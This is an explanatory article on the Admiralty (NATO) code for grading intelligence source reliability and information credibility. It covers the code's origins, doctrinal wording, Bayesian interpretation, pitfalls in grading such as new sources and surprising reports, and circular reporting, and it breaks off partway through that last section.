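# Admiralty and NATO grading of source reliability and information credibility

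## What the two grades say and where they came from

The Admiralty code, which many texts call the NATO system, is a two-character rating of how far to trust a piece of intelligence. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its information. The scheme goes back at least to the British Admiralty of the Second World War. NATO forces still use it, and police forces and cyber security teams have their own versions.

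Suppose a harbour clerk reports that two patrol boats docked at the northern pier on Tuesday night, and an officer marks the report B2. The B means that the clerk is usually reliable. The clerk's earlier reports have mostly held up, though some doubt remains. The 2 applies only to this report and means "probably true". The arrival fits what other reports have established about the harbour, but the officer found no confirmation that definitely came from someone else. Neither character reveals who the clerk is, which matters because intelligence services hide their sources.

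The grader is the officer who assigns the joint rating B2. The reader is whoever later uses that rating to weigh the report, usually a different person and perhaps an analyst at another headquarters weeks later. The reader may have no access to the clerk's file or to the other reports about the harbour that the grader had. The rating has to summarise all of that in two characters, so the code works only to the extent that the reader understands "B2" as the grader meant it.

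Each rating applies to one item of information, not to a whole document. STANAG 2022, a NATO standardization agreement on intelligence reports, calls for evaluating "each separate item of information" in a report wherever possible. If the clerk's message also contained a rumour about the boats' orders, the grader would rate the rumour separately, probably with the same letter and a worse number.

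### The two scales

Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues reproduce the STANAG 2022 scales in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation and their Applicability to Priority Intelligence*. The labels below are NATO's, and the descriptions paraphrase the STANAG's text.

| Letter | Label | The source's history |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted; the grader can depend on it |
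| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt left in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | In occasional use before; deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | In use before, and unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | In use before, and deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No earlier use |

| Number | Label | How the item compares with other information |
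|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly has a different source from the existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is not certain, but earlier reports are good and numerous enough to make it likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a better grade, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
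| 5 | Improbable | Flatly contradicts earlier information, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

The grader bases the letter mainly on the source's own file and the number mainly on everything else the service knows about the subject. The US Army words its levels somewhat differently. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) sets out the Army's version in full. In that version, the grader considers a source's "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency" as well as its history. The two wordings differ in meaning at some levels, especially level 4.

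F and 6, the last grades in their columns, mark a source or report that the grader cannot evaluate, so they sit outside the ranking from best to worst. An E source has a bad history, while an F source has no history or none that helps. A 5 means that other information contradicts the report, and a 6 means that there is no other information to compare it with. STANAG 2511, a later NATO agreement, reserves 6 for items that offer no comparison with any known behaviour of the target. Icard explains both F and 6 by the grader's lack of the evidence that any evaluation would need. Hanson (2015), in *The Admiralty Code*, a paper that recommends the scheme to students, treats an F6 item as "not yet on the scale" and puts E5 at the bottom.

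So only 25 of the 36 possible ratings, A to E combined with 1 to 5, express a judgment on both points. The other eleven leave at least one question open. A reader has grounds to discount an E5 report, but an F6 report could be false, or true and important, so the sensible response is to find out more about the source and the claim.

Ulicny and colleagues still object to F. The scheme seems to assume a fairly small set of sources that a service can follow over time, with newcomers supplying only a little of the information. Military networks now carry reports from many unfamiliar sources, and if every item arrives as F6, an analyst can infer nothing from the grades. They also find it unreasonable to put all newcomers in one class, since most people are comfortable making rough, indirect estimates of how reliable a stranger is. They seem right that an F conveys little, but that is no reason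 to read it as a bad mark.

### Keeping the grades separate

Doctrine also says that neither grade may influence the other, a rule here called separate rating. STANAG 2511 tells officers to consider reliability and credibility "independently of each other", and the US Army's Field Manual 30-5 gives the same instruction for its letters and numerals. If the harbour clerk sends in a story that contradicts everything else on file, the report is a B5, and the grader must not raise it to B3 because of the clerk's reputation. If a known liar's story fits the other reports, it gets E2, and the grader must not lower the credibility grade to match the letter.

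Ratings such as E2 and B5 are harder to use than an A1 or an E5, as Hanson points out. For an E2, he would look at the source's motive for coming forward. He would keep an open mind about a B5 until more information arrives, which might support the claim or show that it was wrong. If the source made a few more such errors, its grade might drop from B to C.

The two grades are meant to be independent because the reader treats them as separate pieces of evidence. If the grader lets the clerk's reputation improve the number from 3 to 2, the reader counts that reputation twice. The reader also loses information if every bad source automatically gets a bad number, because nothing then shows that one of them has given an account that fits the other information. The rule is hard to follow, and Icard reports that officers in practice see the two grades as strongly correlated.

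The literature uses "independent" for both separate rating and independent confirmation, but the two are different. Separate rating concerns the two grades of one report. Independent confirmation requires several reports that agree and whose errors do not share a common origin. A grader can keep the letter and number separate and still give a story a 1 because a second source repeated it, even though that source got it from the first.

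### From the Admiralty to NATO

The usual account is that the Naval Intelligence Division, the British Admiralty's intelligence staff, developed the code during the Second World War. Later research cites Hanson for this, but Hanson describes the Admiralty's part in a single sentence without a source. The papers of the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, which brought together the heads of the British services' intelligence branches, provide better evidence of a naval origin, but they do not settle who devised the scheme or when.

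Minutes of the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee from the early summer of 1940 record that John Godfrey, the Director of Naval Intelligence, asked whether items in the committee's daily summary should carry grades, "e.g., B(2) etc.", to show their reliability. The committee discussed it and decided to leave the summary ungraded. The minutes do not explain what B(2) means, so the members presumably knew already.

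A few weeks later the committee did use grades, in a paper of 4 July 1940 for the War Cabinet on whether Germany was about to invade Britain. Godfrey was one of the four people who signed it. Cox reprints the paper with a commentary in *Imminence of a German Invasion of Great Britain*. The War Cabinet paper's appendix lists seventeen items of evidence, twelve of which have a joint rating: five are A1, four B2, two B3 and one B4. The other five, which include aerial photographs and matters the committee took as known, are marked "Fact" or with a dash. According to Cox, most of the A1 items came from intercepted German air force signals, some of them decrypts of the Enigma cipher, while reports from agents generally got B2.

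The key at the foot of the appendix is shorter than the modern one. It lists A to E for the reliability of the source and 1 to 5 for the "probability of report", with no F or 6. Either somebody added the "cannot be judged" grades later, or the authors left them out of the key because no item needed them. Published accounts do not show which.

The same paper is an early example of a grade that covered a piece of intelligence but not the conclusion drawn from it. One of the A1 items was a decrypt about German air units, most of which would not finish refitting before 15 July. From this the committee inferred that a full-scale invasion was unlikely before the middle of the month, and it believed German preparations were well advanced. In fact, as Cox recounts, Hitler had ordered the armed forces to draw up invasion plans only on 2 July, and later directives made early September the earliest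 date. The best of the decrypts pointed to an air offensive before any landing. A1 may well have been the right grade for the decrypt, but the committee drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In March 1943 the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee (1943) decided that soldiers and airmen should grade their intelligence, "but not inference", by the system that the Royal Navy already used. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Economic Warfare were to adopt it "so far as convenient". This decision is the strongest support for the name "Admiralty code", because it shows that the committee still regarded the system as the navy's nearly three years after the invasion paper. The exclusion of inference has also lasted. STANAG 2511 tells writers of intelligence reports to clearly mark the difference between fact and interpretation.

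The US Army had the scheme in a manual by 1951. American texts up to the 1970s mostly call the number a grade of "accuracy", which modern doctrine has replaced with "credibility". Field Manual 2-22.3, the Army's 2006 handbook for officers who collect intelligence from people, prints the scales in an appendix but, as Ulicny and colleagues observe, does not cite NATO.

The NATO scales appeared in STANAG 2022, then in STANAG 2511 of 2003, and are now in AJP-2.1, a broader manual of intelligence procedures. The ratification draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* places evaluation in the processing stage, after staff collate incoming material and before they analyse it. The finished edition, NATO (2016), came out on 6 June 2016 and replaced NATO's *Intelligence Procedures* (2002). Commercial standards catalogues list it as current, so it is the text to use in 2026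 unless NATO has issued a successor that the catalogues have missed.

### Into cyber security

Security teams face a version of the grader's problem when other organisations warn them about attacks, because they have to decide which of many warnings to act on. In *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2017), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Kantor, Egan and colleagues looked for the way such warnings expressed confidence and found no established practice. One system administrator told them of checking an entry or so in an automated feed of threat reports and seeing no field for confidence. Almost everyone they consulted thought a standard code would greatly improve matters. When they searched other sectors for models, they kept coming back to the intelligence services, and the Admiralty code is among the schemes they describe.

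MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations exchange threat reports, has a set of tags called *Admiralty Scale* that includes the six letters, the six numbers and their NATO labels. An analyst can use these tags to give a suspicious internet address the same B or 2 that a naval officer would have given a harbour report.

People who copy the scale sometimes change what the letters mean. *Source Rating*, a page in a personal collection of cyber threat research, keeps six letters but gives D to sources of unknown reliability and F to those that are "unreliable or deceptive", and it advises excluding F material from decisions entirely. This is one person's project, so it does not show how common the change is. But a reader who learned the letters there would discard an F6 report from a NATO grader, even though the grader had only been unable to check it.

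### Odds and the likelihood ratio

A reader who wants to get from a graded report to a probability needs one rule, Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the reader's odds before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds after it arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if its content is true than if it is false.

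Before hearing from the clerk in the harbour example, the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that two patrol boats docked on Tuesday, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the clerk would send this report 80% of the time if the boats had come, and 10% of the time if they had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Multiplying 1/4 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%.

If a source would send the same report whether or not the boats had come, the report has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. A report with a ratio below 1 makes the claim less likely. The 8 in the example is invented, because NATO's scales don't assign a ratio to a B or a 2.

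## Grading the source

The letter B on the clerk's report depends on who the officer treats as the source, how that source's earlier reports turned out, and what the officer knows about the source's access, competence and motives. Doctrine mentions all of these but attaches no numbers to them, so two careful officers with the same file could reasonably write different letters.

### Who the letter describes

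A report often passes through several hands. Perhaps a dockhand saw the two patrol boats and told the clerk, the clerk told the officer who runs him as an agent, and the officer's unit sent the report to headquarters. If the clerk saw the boats himself, the letter applies to him. If he only repeated the dockhand's story, his good record shows mainly that he repeats things accurately and picks decent informants. Suppose the dockhand is right about ships 90% of the time, and the clerk correctly passes on what he hears 90% of the time. Ignoring the rare case where two mistakes cancel out, the report is right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, less often than either man alone.

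Doctrines differ on which link to grade. Under the US Army's *FM 2-22.3* (2006), the grader relies on "previous reporting from that source". Under the ratification draft of NATO's current doctrine, the grader rates the reliability of "the collection capability", which can mean a sensor, a patrol or a whole unit. If the unit that runs the clerk gets a B, the grade describes the unit's reports in general, and it may run other agents who are often wrong.

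Cyber security teams tend to grade the sender. Acting first on threat reports from organisations on one's own "trusted" list won strong support from the experts Kantor and colleagues consulted. An administrator with more warnings than anyone could act on probably needs some shortcut like this. But trusted organisations also forward other people's reports, and the data attached to a report rarely shows what else fed into it. A grader who knows which link in the chain the reliability letter describes can at least say so in the text of the report, since the letter can't show it.

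### What "reliable" means

In the STANAG 2022 wording, the letter depends on how much the service has used a source and how reliable the source has proved. Only D implies a rough frequency, because a D source has been unreliable more often than not and so was presumably right less than half the time. C depends partly on the amount of use, because it describes a source used occasionally. A standards catalogue lists the later agreement, STANAG 2511, NATO's *Intelligence Reports*, as withdrawn in July 2013. The AJP-2.1 draft gives the six labels without definitions, so an officer working from it alone has to decide how "usually" reliable differs from "fairly" reliable.

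The American definitions in *FM 2-22.3* are fuller, but they combine the source's history with his authenticity, trustworthiness and competency. Authenticity presumably means that the source is who he claims to be, trustworthiness that he is honest, and competency that he can observe and report accurately. Letters C and D have the same history clause, that the source "has provided valid information in the past", and differ only in whether the doubt about him is ordinary or "significant". The record alone therefore cannot separate a C from a D, since one valid report in twenty would satisfy the clause for either.

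The definition of E is too narrow, because it requires a source to lack all of authenticity, trustworthiness and competency, and to have a history of invalid information. Suppose an honest, genuine informant has been wrong every time because he cannot tell one ship from another. He lacks only competency, so he does not quite fit E, and he has never provided valid information, so he does not fit D either. Any sensible officer would still give him an E, but would have to ignore the definition and go by the label.

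Graders using the two wordings can also give different letters to the same record. A frequently used source with 8 true reports out of 20 is a D in NATO's older wording, but an American grader with only ordinary doubts could choose C. A source with three reports, all true, looks like a C under STANAG 2022 because it has been used only occasionally. Under the American wording, the same source might get an A if nobody had any doubts about it.

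Icard reads the letters as degrees of trust in the source's honesty. That reading seems too narrow, because the definition also includes competency. An honest clerk who confuses patrol boats with minesweepers makes errors in no particular direction, and a better-trained observer could correct many of them. A clerk paid by the other side makes errors that all favor that side. Both might be right 60% of the time and receive the same letter, though an officer would want to handle them differently.

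Motive also explains why a good history can mislead. A hostile service that controls the clerk can let him send true but harmless reports until he has earned a B, then use him for one important lie. Under NATO's draft, analysts should consider a source's motivations during interpretation, after the evaluation that produces the letter. They "should also consider" access during evaluation, but the draft doesn't specify whether poor access should lower the letter or the number. The clerk can see the pier from his window but has no obvious way of knowing the boats' orders. If access affects the letter, he might deserve a B for the arrival and a D for the orders in the same message.

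Some evidence suggests that trained officers apply the letters fairly consistently. In a 1968 study of US Army ratings that Icard describes, the officers' letters differed from the instructor's solution about 15% of the time, compared with about 49% for the numbers. This suggests that the officers had learned to use the letters as the instructor did, but it is not evidence that sources with better letters were right more often.

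### From a record to an estimate

To estimate how often a source is right, the grader first has to find out which of its earlier reports were checked. A report counts as checked if the service later established, independently of the source, whether it was true. Suppose the clerk has sent 50 reports, the service has checked 20, and 18 of those were true.

The simplest estimate is 18/20, or 0.90, but that rule would give a source with two true reports out of two a perfect score. A standard correction starts from a uniform prior, which means that before seeing the record the grader considers every reliability *r* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If each report is true with the same probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of a particular record with *k* true reports out of *n* is proportional to

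r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability distribution for *r*, a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. Its mean is

estimated reliability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 19/22, or about 0.86, for the clerk and 3/4 for the source with two out of two. The estimates are fairly close, but the second is much more uncertain.

| Record | Estimated reliability | Range containing *r* with 95% probability |
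|---|---|---|
| No checked reports | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 2 true out of 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| 18 true out of 20 | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 180 true out of 200 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

A source with two true reports out of two still has a one in eight chance of being wrong more often than right. For the clerk, the chance is about one in 9,000. Both sources could plausibly be marked B, and a reader who sees only the letter cannot tell them apart.

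Doctrine doesn't specify how many reports are enough. It also sets no numerical boundaries between the letters, although Kantor and colleagues point out that any algorithm for combining graded reports would need them. For illustration, they take the highest reliability to mean the top 20% of the scale. If B to E also get 20% each, the source with two out of two has a 49% chance of belonging in A, 30% in B, 15% in C and 6% in D or E. The clerk, with twenty checked reports, has an 82% chance of belonging in A and nearly all the rest in B, so twenty reports narrow the choice to two letters but don't quite settle it.

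The calculation assumes that all the reports are of the same kind, which they seldom are. Suppose 15 of the clerk's checked reports were about ships arriving, all of them true, and 5 were about cargo, 3 of them true. The separate estimates are 16/17, or 0.94, for arrivals and 4/7, or 0.57, for cargo. The combined estimate of 0.86 is too low for arrivals and much too high for cargo. Giving the source a separate letter for each subject would fix this, but the samples would be smaller and the estimates more uncertain. A single letter on a report doesn't show whether the grader rated the source overall or on that subject alone.

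A source can also have a high share of true reports because the questions are easy. Suppose warships visit a quiet harbour on one night in twenty, and an observer reports "no warships" every night without looking. He is right 95% of the time, better than the clerk, so a grader who only counts true reports would give him a high letter grade for reliability. But his report is the same whether or not warships are there, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence.

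For a sensor, evaluators may have a better starting point than past reports. NATO's draft tells them to use their knowledge of the sensor's accuracy, which could come from trials before the first mission that nobody could run on a harbour clerk. A radar that has passed thousands of these trials has a useful record on its first day in service, at least under similar conditions.

### Reports that nobody checked

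In the example, 30 of the clerk's 50 reports remain unchecked. His real share of true reports could be anywhere from 36% (18/50), if all 30 are false, to 96% (48/50), if all 30 are true. The estimate of 0.86 is reasonable only if the 20 checked reports are a fair sample of the 50, which there are good reasons to doubt.

One reason is that a true report is often easier to confirm than a false one is to refute. An aerial photograph of a patrol boat at the pier confirms the clerk's report, but a photograph of an empty pier leaves it unresolved, because the boat may have left an hour earlier. If 30 of his 50 reports were true and 20 false, and the service confirmed 60% of the true ones but refuted only 10% of the false ones, the file would contain 18 confirmed reports and 2 refuted ones. That is the same record that gave an estimate of 0.86, even though the clerk is right only 60% of the time.

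The same thing can happen with warnings about cyber attacks. A system administrator told Kantor and colleagues that a state fusion center, an office that pools threat information, had asked the administrator's organisation to check its logs because a match would raise the center's confidence. Finding no match would prove much less, since the attack might never have reached that organisation. Checking can also be skewed against a source, if a service investigates it only after something has gone wrong. The safest remedy is to pick some reports at random and try hard to find out whether each is true. Where that is impossible, a grader can still record "18 true, 2 false, 30 unchecked" instead of "18 out of 20".

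Even a refuted report may not damage its source's record, because whoever discovers the error, often an analyst far from the original officer, has to report it back up the chain. That chain has to exist even if the reader cannot see all of it. Kantor and colleagues point out that errors are also hard to trace when a conclusion draws on several items. Suppose an analyst combines the clerk's report with a radio intercept and an older photograph, and concludes that a convoy will sail on Friday, but it doesn't. One or more of the three items may have been wrong, or all three may have been right and the analyst may have put them together badly. In 2017 Kantor and colleagues could find no research on how to trace such errors to their origin, and they expected the problem to grow as organisations shared more reports automatically.

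### When old grades become the record

Checking past reports takes time, but each already has a credibility grade, so a grader may be tempted to see that the clerk's are mostly 2s and mark him B. The American definitions allow this because they refer to a history of "valid information" without explaining how its validity was established. *FM 2-22.3* also treats a report graded 5 as one considered false, though a report gets a 5 partly because other information contradicts it.

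The credibility number mostly measures how well a report fits what the service already believes. Suppose the service's current view is right on 70% of a series of yes-or-no questions. An excellent source is right on 90% of them, and his errors are independent of the service's. His reports agree with the service when both are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time, and when both are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time. So he gets good numbers on only 66% of his reports. A second source who just repeats the service's current view is right only 70% of the time but gets good numbers on all of his reports.

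If the grader bases the letters on those numbers, the flatterer gets an A and the better source perhaps a C. Analysts then give more weight to the flatterer's reports, the service becomes more confident in its existing view, and the other source's disagreements look even less credible. This can happen even when everyone follows the rule of rating source and information separately, because this year's letter still depends on last year's numbers.

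It is hard to tell from the doctrine how often this happens in real services. Keeping separate records of the grade a report received on arrival and what the service later learned about its truth would prevent it. The AJP-2.1 draft allows analysts to skip the formal rating in some cases and evaluate the report mentally, so even the record of initial grades is incomplete.

### New sources

*FM 2-22.3* requires an F for a source with no previous reporting. Icard also applies F to a source who has delivered nothing relevant before. The clerk's grade for his rumour about the boats' orders could depend on which definition is used. He has a reporting history, so *FM 2-22.3* does not require an F. Under Icard's definition, his 20 checked reports about ships and cargo might not support a grade of A to E on naval orders.

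In the table above, the estimated reliability of 0.50 for a source with no checked reports comes entirely from the uniform prior, so F does not mean "right half the time". A service with good records can usually make a better estimate by looking at similar sources. Suppose that walk-in informants who ask for money have been right 30% of the time, and the grader counts that experience as ten earlier reports, three of them true. After two true reports out of two, a new walk-in who asks for money has an estimated reliability of (3 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 0.42, compared with 0.75 under the uniform prior. After 18 true reports out of 20, the two estimates are closer, at 0.70 and 0.86, because the prior matters less as the record grows.

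This gives a rough answer to the complaint that F puts all newcomers in one class. The grader can keep the F, because the source still has no track record, and add a line about the kind of source and how that kind has performed. Neither doctrine specifies when a source should stop being graded F. Under the American rule, F is no longer compulsory once the source has made one earlier report, even if nobody has checked that report.

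## Grading the report

The number on the clerk's report depends on what the service knows about the harbour, not the clerk. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, points out that the number rates how likely the reported fact is, given all other available information, rather than whether someone reported it accurately. If the clerk faithfully passes on a false rumour that conflicts with everything on file, the rumour still deserves a bad number.

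### Working out a number

The grader first states the claim precisely enough that an observation could settle it. "Patrol boat 14 was at the northern pier at dawn on Thursday" is precise enough, but "naval activity is increasing" is consistent with almost anything on file. The grader then lists the other information that bears on the claim, with its date and origin. This list excludes the clerk's record, which the reliability letter already covers, and his earlier messages about the same event, since he cannot corroborate his own report.

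The grader then has to separate confirmation from consistency. Confirmation comes from another report of the same event by someone who did not get the story from the clerk. A claim is consistent if it fits what usually happens. If patrol boats have docked on most Tuesdays this year, a report of two boats last Tuesday fits the pattern, but it would fit equally well if the clerk had stayed at home and invented it. The pattern raises the prior odds that boats came but is not evidence that he saw them.

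A source who knows what the service expects can easily produce a consistent story. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence and Counterintelligence Problems during the Korean Conflict* (1955) warns interrogators about leading questions for this reason. Prisoners who guessed what the interrogator wanted to hear would say it, then tell a different story the next day. The same study describes prisoners who acquired several identification numbers on their way to the rear, so a grader at headquarters could have mistaken two statements from the same man for confirmation.

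Suppose the harbour file covers two years. Patrol boats call most weeks, a fuel barge comes on most Fridays, and nobody has ever reported naval mines there. The clerk now sends three reports. The table gives each one a number under NATO's 2003 wording (STANAG 2511) and the US Army wording that Icard reproduces.

| Claim | Other information | NATO, 2003 | US Army | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol boat 14 was at the pier at dawn on Thursday | An aerial photograph taken at that time shows it there | 1 | 1 | True |
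| The fuel barge came on Friday | It comes on most Fridays; no other report about this one | 3, perhaps 2 | 2 | False |
| Soldiers loaded mines onto two patrol boats on Saturday night | No sign of mines in two years; no other report about Saturday | 4 or 5 | 4 | True |

The first report is easy to grade if the grader considers only its exact claim. If the clerk had added that boat 14 docked at nine the evening before, the photograph could not confirm that part, which would need its own credibility number.

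An American grader can give the claim about the barge a 2 because it is unconfirmed but "consistent with other information on the subject". NATO's level 3 seems the natural choice under the 2003 wording, since the claim has too little confirmation for a better grade and doesn't conflict with known behaviour. But a NATO grader could defend a 2 by counting two years of Friday arrivals as good and plentiful earlier reporting.

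The claim about the mines is even harder to grade. To choose between NATO's 4 and 5, graders have to decide for themselves how sharply it conflicts with the boats' known behaviour. The American level 5 requires other information that contradicts the report. Nobody has reported that the boats spent Saturday night without mines, so the American grader has reason to choose 4.

The false report about the barge received a better credibility rating than the true one about the mines. That alone doesn't mean anyone graded badly, because the barge report was more likely to be true given the information in the file.

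Even trained officers find these choices difficult. Samet notes that in the US Army study where about half of the officers' numbers differed from the instructor's, a flow diagram of simple questions did not improve the ratings. The diagram may have been poor, but the result also suggests that a careful procedure does not help much when the definitions allow several answers. When Samet asked 37 US Army captains whether the number or the letter was easier to rate, they split almost evenly, with 19 choosing the number and 18 the letter.

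### Confirmation and probability

In NATO's 2003 wording, level 1 depends on where the information came from, while the labels for levels 2 to 5 are degrees of probability. The five levels form a single order only if a confirmed report is always more likely to be true than an unconfirmed one.

Samet doubted that it always is, and raised the case of a few sources who confirm each other's reports of something highly improbable. Suppose the channel is so shallow that the grader puts the chance of a cruiser in the harbour at 1 in 1,000. Two observers who have not spoken to each other report a cruiser. Each is eight times as likely to report a cruiser when one is there as when none is, and their errors are independent. The likelihood ratios multiply to 64, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 64:999, which is a probability of about 6%.

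The second observer's report meets the 2003 definition of level 1, because it certainly has a different source from the existing information. Yet the cruiser probably isn't there, and the barge, graded only 3, was much more likely to have come. A third such observer would raise the probability of the cruiser to 34%, and a fourth to about 80%, so enough confirmation can outweigh a low prior. But level 1 has no minimum number of confirming sources, and the number needed depends on how improbable the claim was initially.

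The cruiser reports also contradict earlier information about the harbour, so they fit NATO's level 5 as well as level 1. Under the American wording, a confirmed report that contradicts other information fits none of levels 1 to 5. Level 1 requires a report to be both confirmed and consistent with other information, and levels 2 to 5 are for unconfirmed reports.

NATO's 2016 manual of intelligence procedures changed the label of level 1 from "confirmed by other sources" to "completely credible". This makes the five labels look more like one scale, since a grader can now reserve the 1 for reports that are almost certainly true. The two cruiser reports would not deserve a 1 under the new label, but an unconfirmed report of something nearly certain might.

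The change loses information, because the old 1 recorded a fact about the evidence and the new 1 records only how strongly the grader believes the report. A 1 from 2017, unlike one from 2010, does not show that the report was confirmed. "Credible" is also a poor choice of word in a scheme that grades the source separately, since people apply it to witnesses as much as to what they say. Catalogues disagree on whether the 2016 edition is still in force. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, lists it as inactive, so a later text may have changed the wording again.

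### Reports with nothing to compare

Suppose the clerk reports that the harbour master has a new deputy, and the service has never collected anything on the harbour master's staff. Under NATO's 2003 wording this is a 6, because the file provides no basis for comparison. The American definitions allow either a 4 or a 6. Level 4 covers a claim that is unconfirmed but possible, with "no other information on the subject", and level 6 covers a claim that the grader has no basis for evaluating. But the number is supposed to rest on other information, so when there is none, the grader seems to have no basis for evaluating the claim.

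The distinction between 4 and 6 would still work poorly if graders gave a 4 when general knowledge shows that a claim is at least possible, and a 6 when they cannot tell even that. Nearly everything a source reports is possible, so this rule would rarely produce a 6. This report would get a 4, because harbour masters do have deputies. But level 4 is labelled "doubtfully true", so a grader with no reason to doubt the claim about the new deputy would have to call it doubtful.

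Icard reads levels 2 to 5 as decreasing consistency with the other evidence, with "weak consistency" at level 4. That description fits a report with a little support, but not the deputy example, because the file contains no other evidence to compare the claim with.

The overlap matters because a reader who sees a 6 knows to look at the letter and perhaps ask for more information, while a reader who sees a 4 may conclude that something counts against the claim. Samet observes that when no other information exists, the expected accuracy of a report is the reliability of its source. If the clerk is right about 86% of the time on matters like this, "doubtful" is a poor description of his report, and the letter B already conveys what the service knows.

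A 6 therefore seems the better grade for the new deputy. Samet also has a fair complaint about that level: it gives an analyst an easy way out of a difficult evaluation. A grader might be tempted to use it that way for the mines, where the file contains two years of relevant information and the difficulty is deciding how much that information should count.

### Reports of something new

If graders give good numbers to reports that agree with known behaviour, they will usually give a bad number to the first accurate report of a change. The clerk's report about the mines conflicts with the file because the navy has started to do something new. A report that the boats were on their usual patrols would have got a better number but given no warning of the change.

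Other parts of the intelligence process can make this worse. The ratification draft of NATO's *AJP-2.1* tells staff to work out an opponent's possible courses of action, for example from its doctrine and previous experience, and to provide "as far as is possible, a single intelligence narrative". A commander needs some agreed picture of the enemy, but graders who all compare new reports with that picture will tend to give low credibility grades to the same early signs that it is wrong. If readers then discard everything marked 5, the file will still not mention mines when the second report about them arrives.

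The weight the file deserves depends on how well the service was watching. Two years without a report of mines is strong evidence if an observer could see the boats being loaded every week, but weak evidence if the navy loads mines at night in a closed shed. The definitions treat both cases as conflict with known behaviour, so the grader has to adjust for the difference.

Irwin and Mandel (2019) use the Korean War as an example of the danger. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. General Douglas MacArthur's Far East Command, the American headquarters in Tokyo, had a liaison office in Seoul, and his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, claimed that the office had 16 agents in the North. If officers ignored the agents' warnings because an invasion did not fit the accepted view, the rule clearly did harm.

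The evidence only partly supports that story. According to the CIA's *Two Strategic Intel Mistakes*, officers in the liaison office were suspicious of the agents' loyalty and reporting. Those doubts would have justified a poor letter for the agents, whatever number their warnings received.

Some of the other intelligence on file was consistent with a coming war. According to the CIA's *The Korean War Controversy*, the agency noted on 13 January 1950 that North Korean forces were continuing to move south toward the 38th parallel, the dividing line between the two states, and were acquiring armour and heavy equipment. It did not expect an imminent invasion. A warning from an agent that spring would have agreed with the known troop movements but conflicted with the official estimate of what they meant, so a grader could have defended a 3 or a 4.

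Firm confirmation would have been hard to find. Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War* (2025) concludes that intercepted communications gave no warning of the invasion. Early in 1950, the CIA had judged from human sources that North Korea was capable of invading, but there was no reliable information about its intentions.

By one account, some warnings did get through. Lucas's newspaper story *Army Intelligence Warned of War*, datelined Tokyo, 1 September, reports that on 10 March Far East Command intelligence said it had reliable reports of a coming invasion. The story needs some caution, because by September the command had an obvious interest in showing that it had foreseen the war. If the story is right, headquarters treated at least some of the warnings as reliable and passed them on. To blame the credibility rule, we would need to know what numbers officers gave these reports and why.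 Without that evidence, Korea looks too much like a case of poor coverage and doubtful agents to show that the rule led officers to discount a good warning.

The best defence of the rule is that surprising claims are less likely to be true. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the navy will load mines in any given week, and the clerk is 20 times as likely to report mines when the navy is loading them as when it isn't. His report raises the odds from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of about 29%, so "doubtful" is a reasonable label. A grader who marked every such report "probably true" would be wrong most of the time, and commanders would soon stop listening to warnings.

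But the report has also raised the probability of mines in the shipping lane more than fourteenfold, to 29%, which is high enough to act on. A routine report that moved a claim from 90% to 95% would get a much better credibility rating but change almost nothing. The rating can be a fair estimate of probability but a bad guide to which reports deserve attention.

The defence also fails if the reader treats a 4 or a 5 as evidence against the claim. A reader who starts at 2% and lowers that estimate because of the 4 will be less worried about mines than if the clerk had never written. The grader has already allowed for how surprising the claim is, so the reader is counting the surprise twice.

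A sentence beside the number would prevent much of this. For example, "First report of mines here; conflicts only with past practice" explains the 4 and shows that no one has contradicted the clerk. Staff also don't have to grade the report before sending the warning, because the draft of NATO's manual allows them to send urgent material before processing it if they attach the appropriate caveats.

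## Checking that confirmations are independent

Under NATO's 2003 wording, a grader who gives a report a 1 must be certain that the confirmation came from a different source. This is hard to establish because intelligence services pass reports to one another and hide where they came from. A service may get its own report back from a foreign service in different words and mistake it for independent confirmation. This is an example of circular reporting, in which one original report returns through several channels and graders count it as several.

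### How one report becomes several

Suppose the harbour clerk tells his officer on Wednesday that two patrol boats docked the night before. The officer's service grades the report B2 and sends it to an allied service. To protect the clerk, it describes him only as "a source with good access". The ally's analysts reword the item as "two naval craft at the north quay" in a weekly summary and leave out the name of the service that supplied it. A third service receives the summary and, ten days later, sends the item to the officer's service as information from "a partner".

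The grader there now has two messages with different senders, dates and wording, and no sign that the later one began with the clerk. NATO's draft doctrine allows the reliability letter to cover a whole collecting unit, so the grader may well treat the third service as a separate source. On that reading the report has two different sources, and the clerk's B2 becomes a B1. This error arises even though nobody has lied and every service has protected its sources.

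The mistake can then spread. The clerk's file now contains one more "confirmed" report, which improves his track record even though nobody checked anything. If his service sends out the new grade, the ally's analysts will think someone has confirmed their own item.

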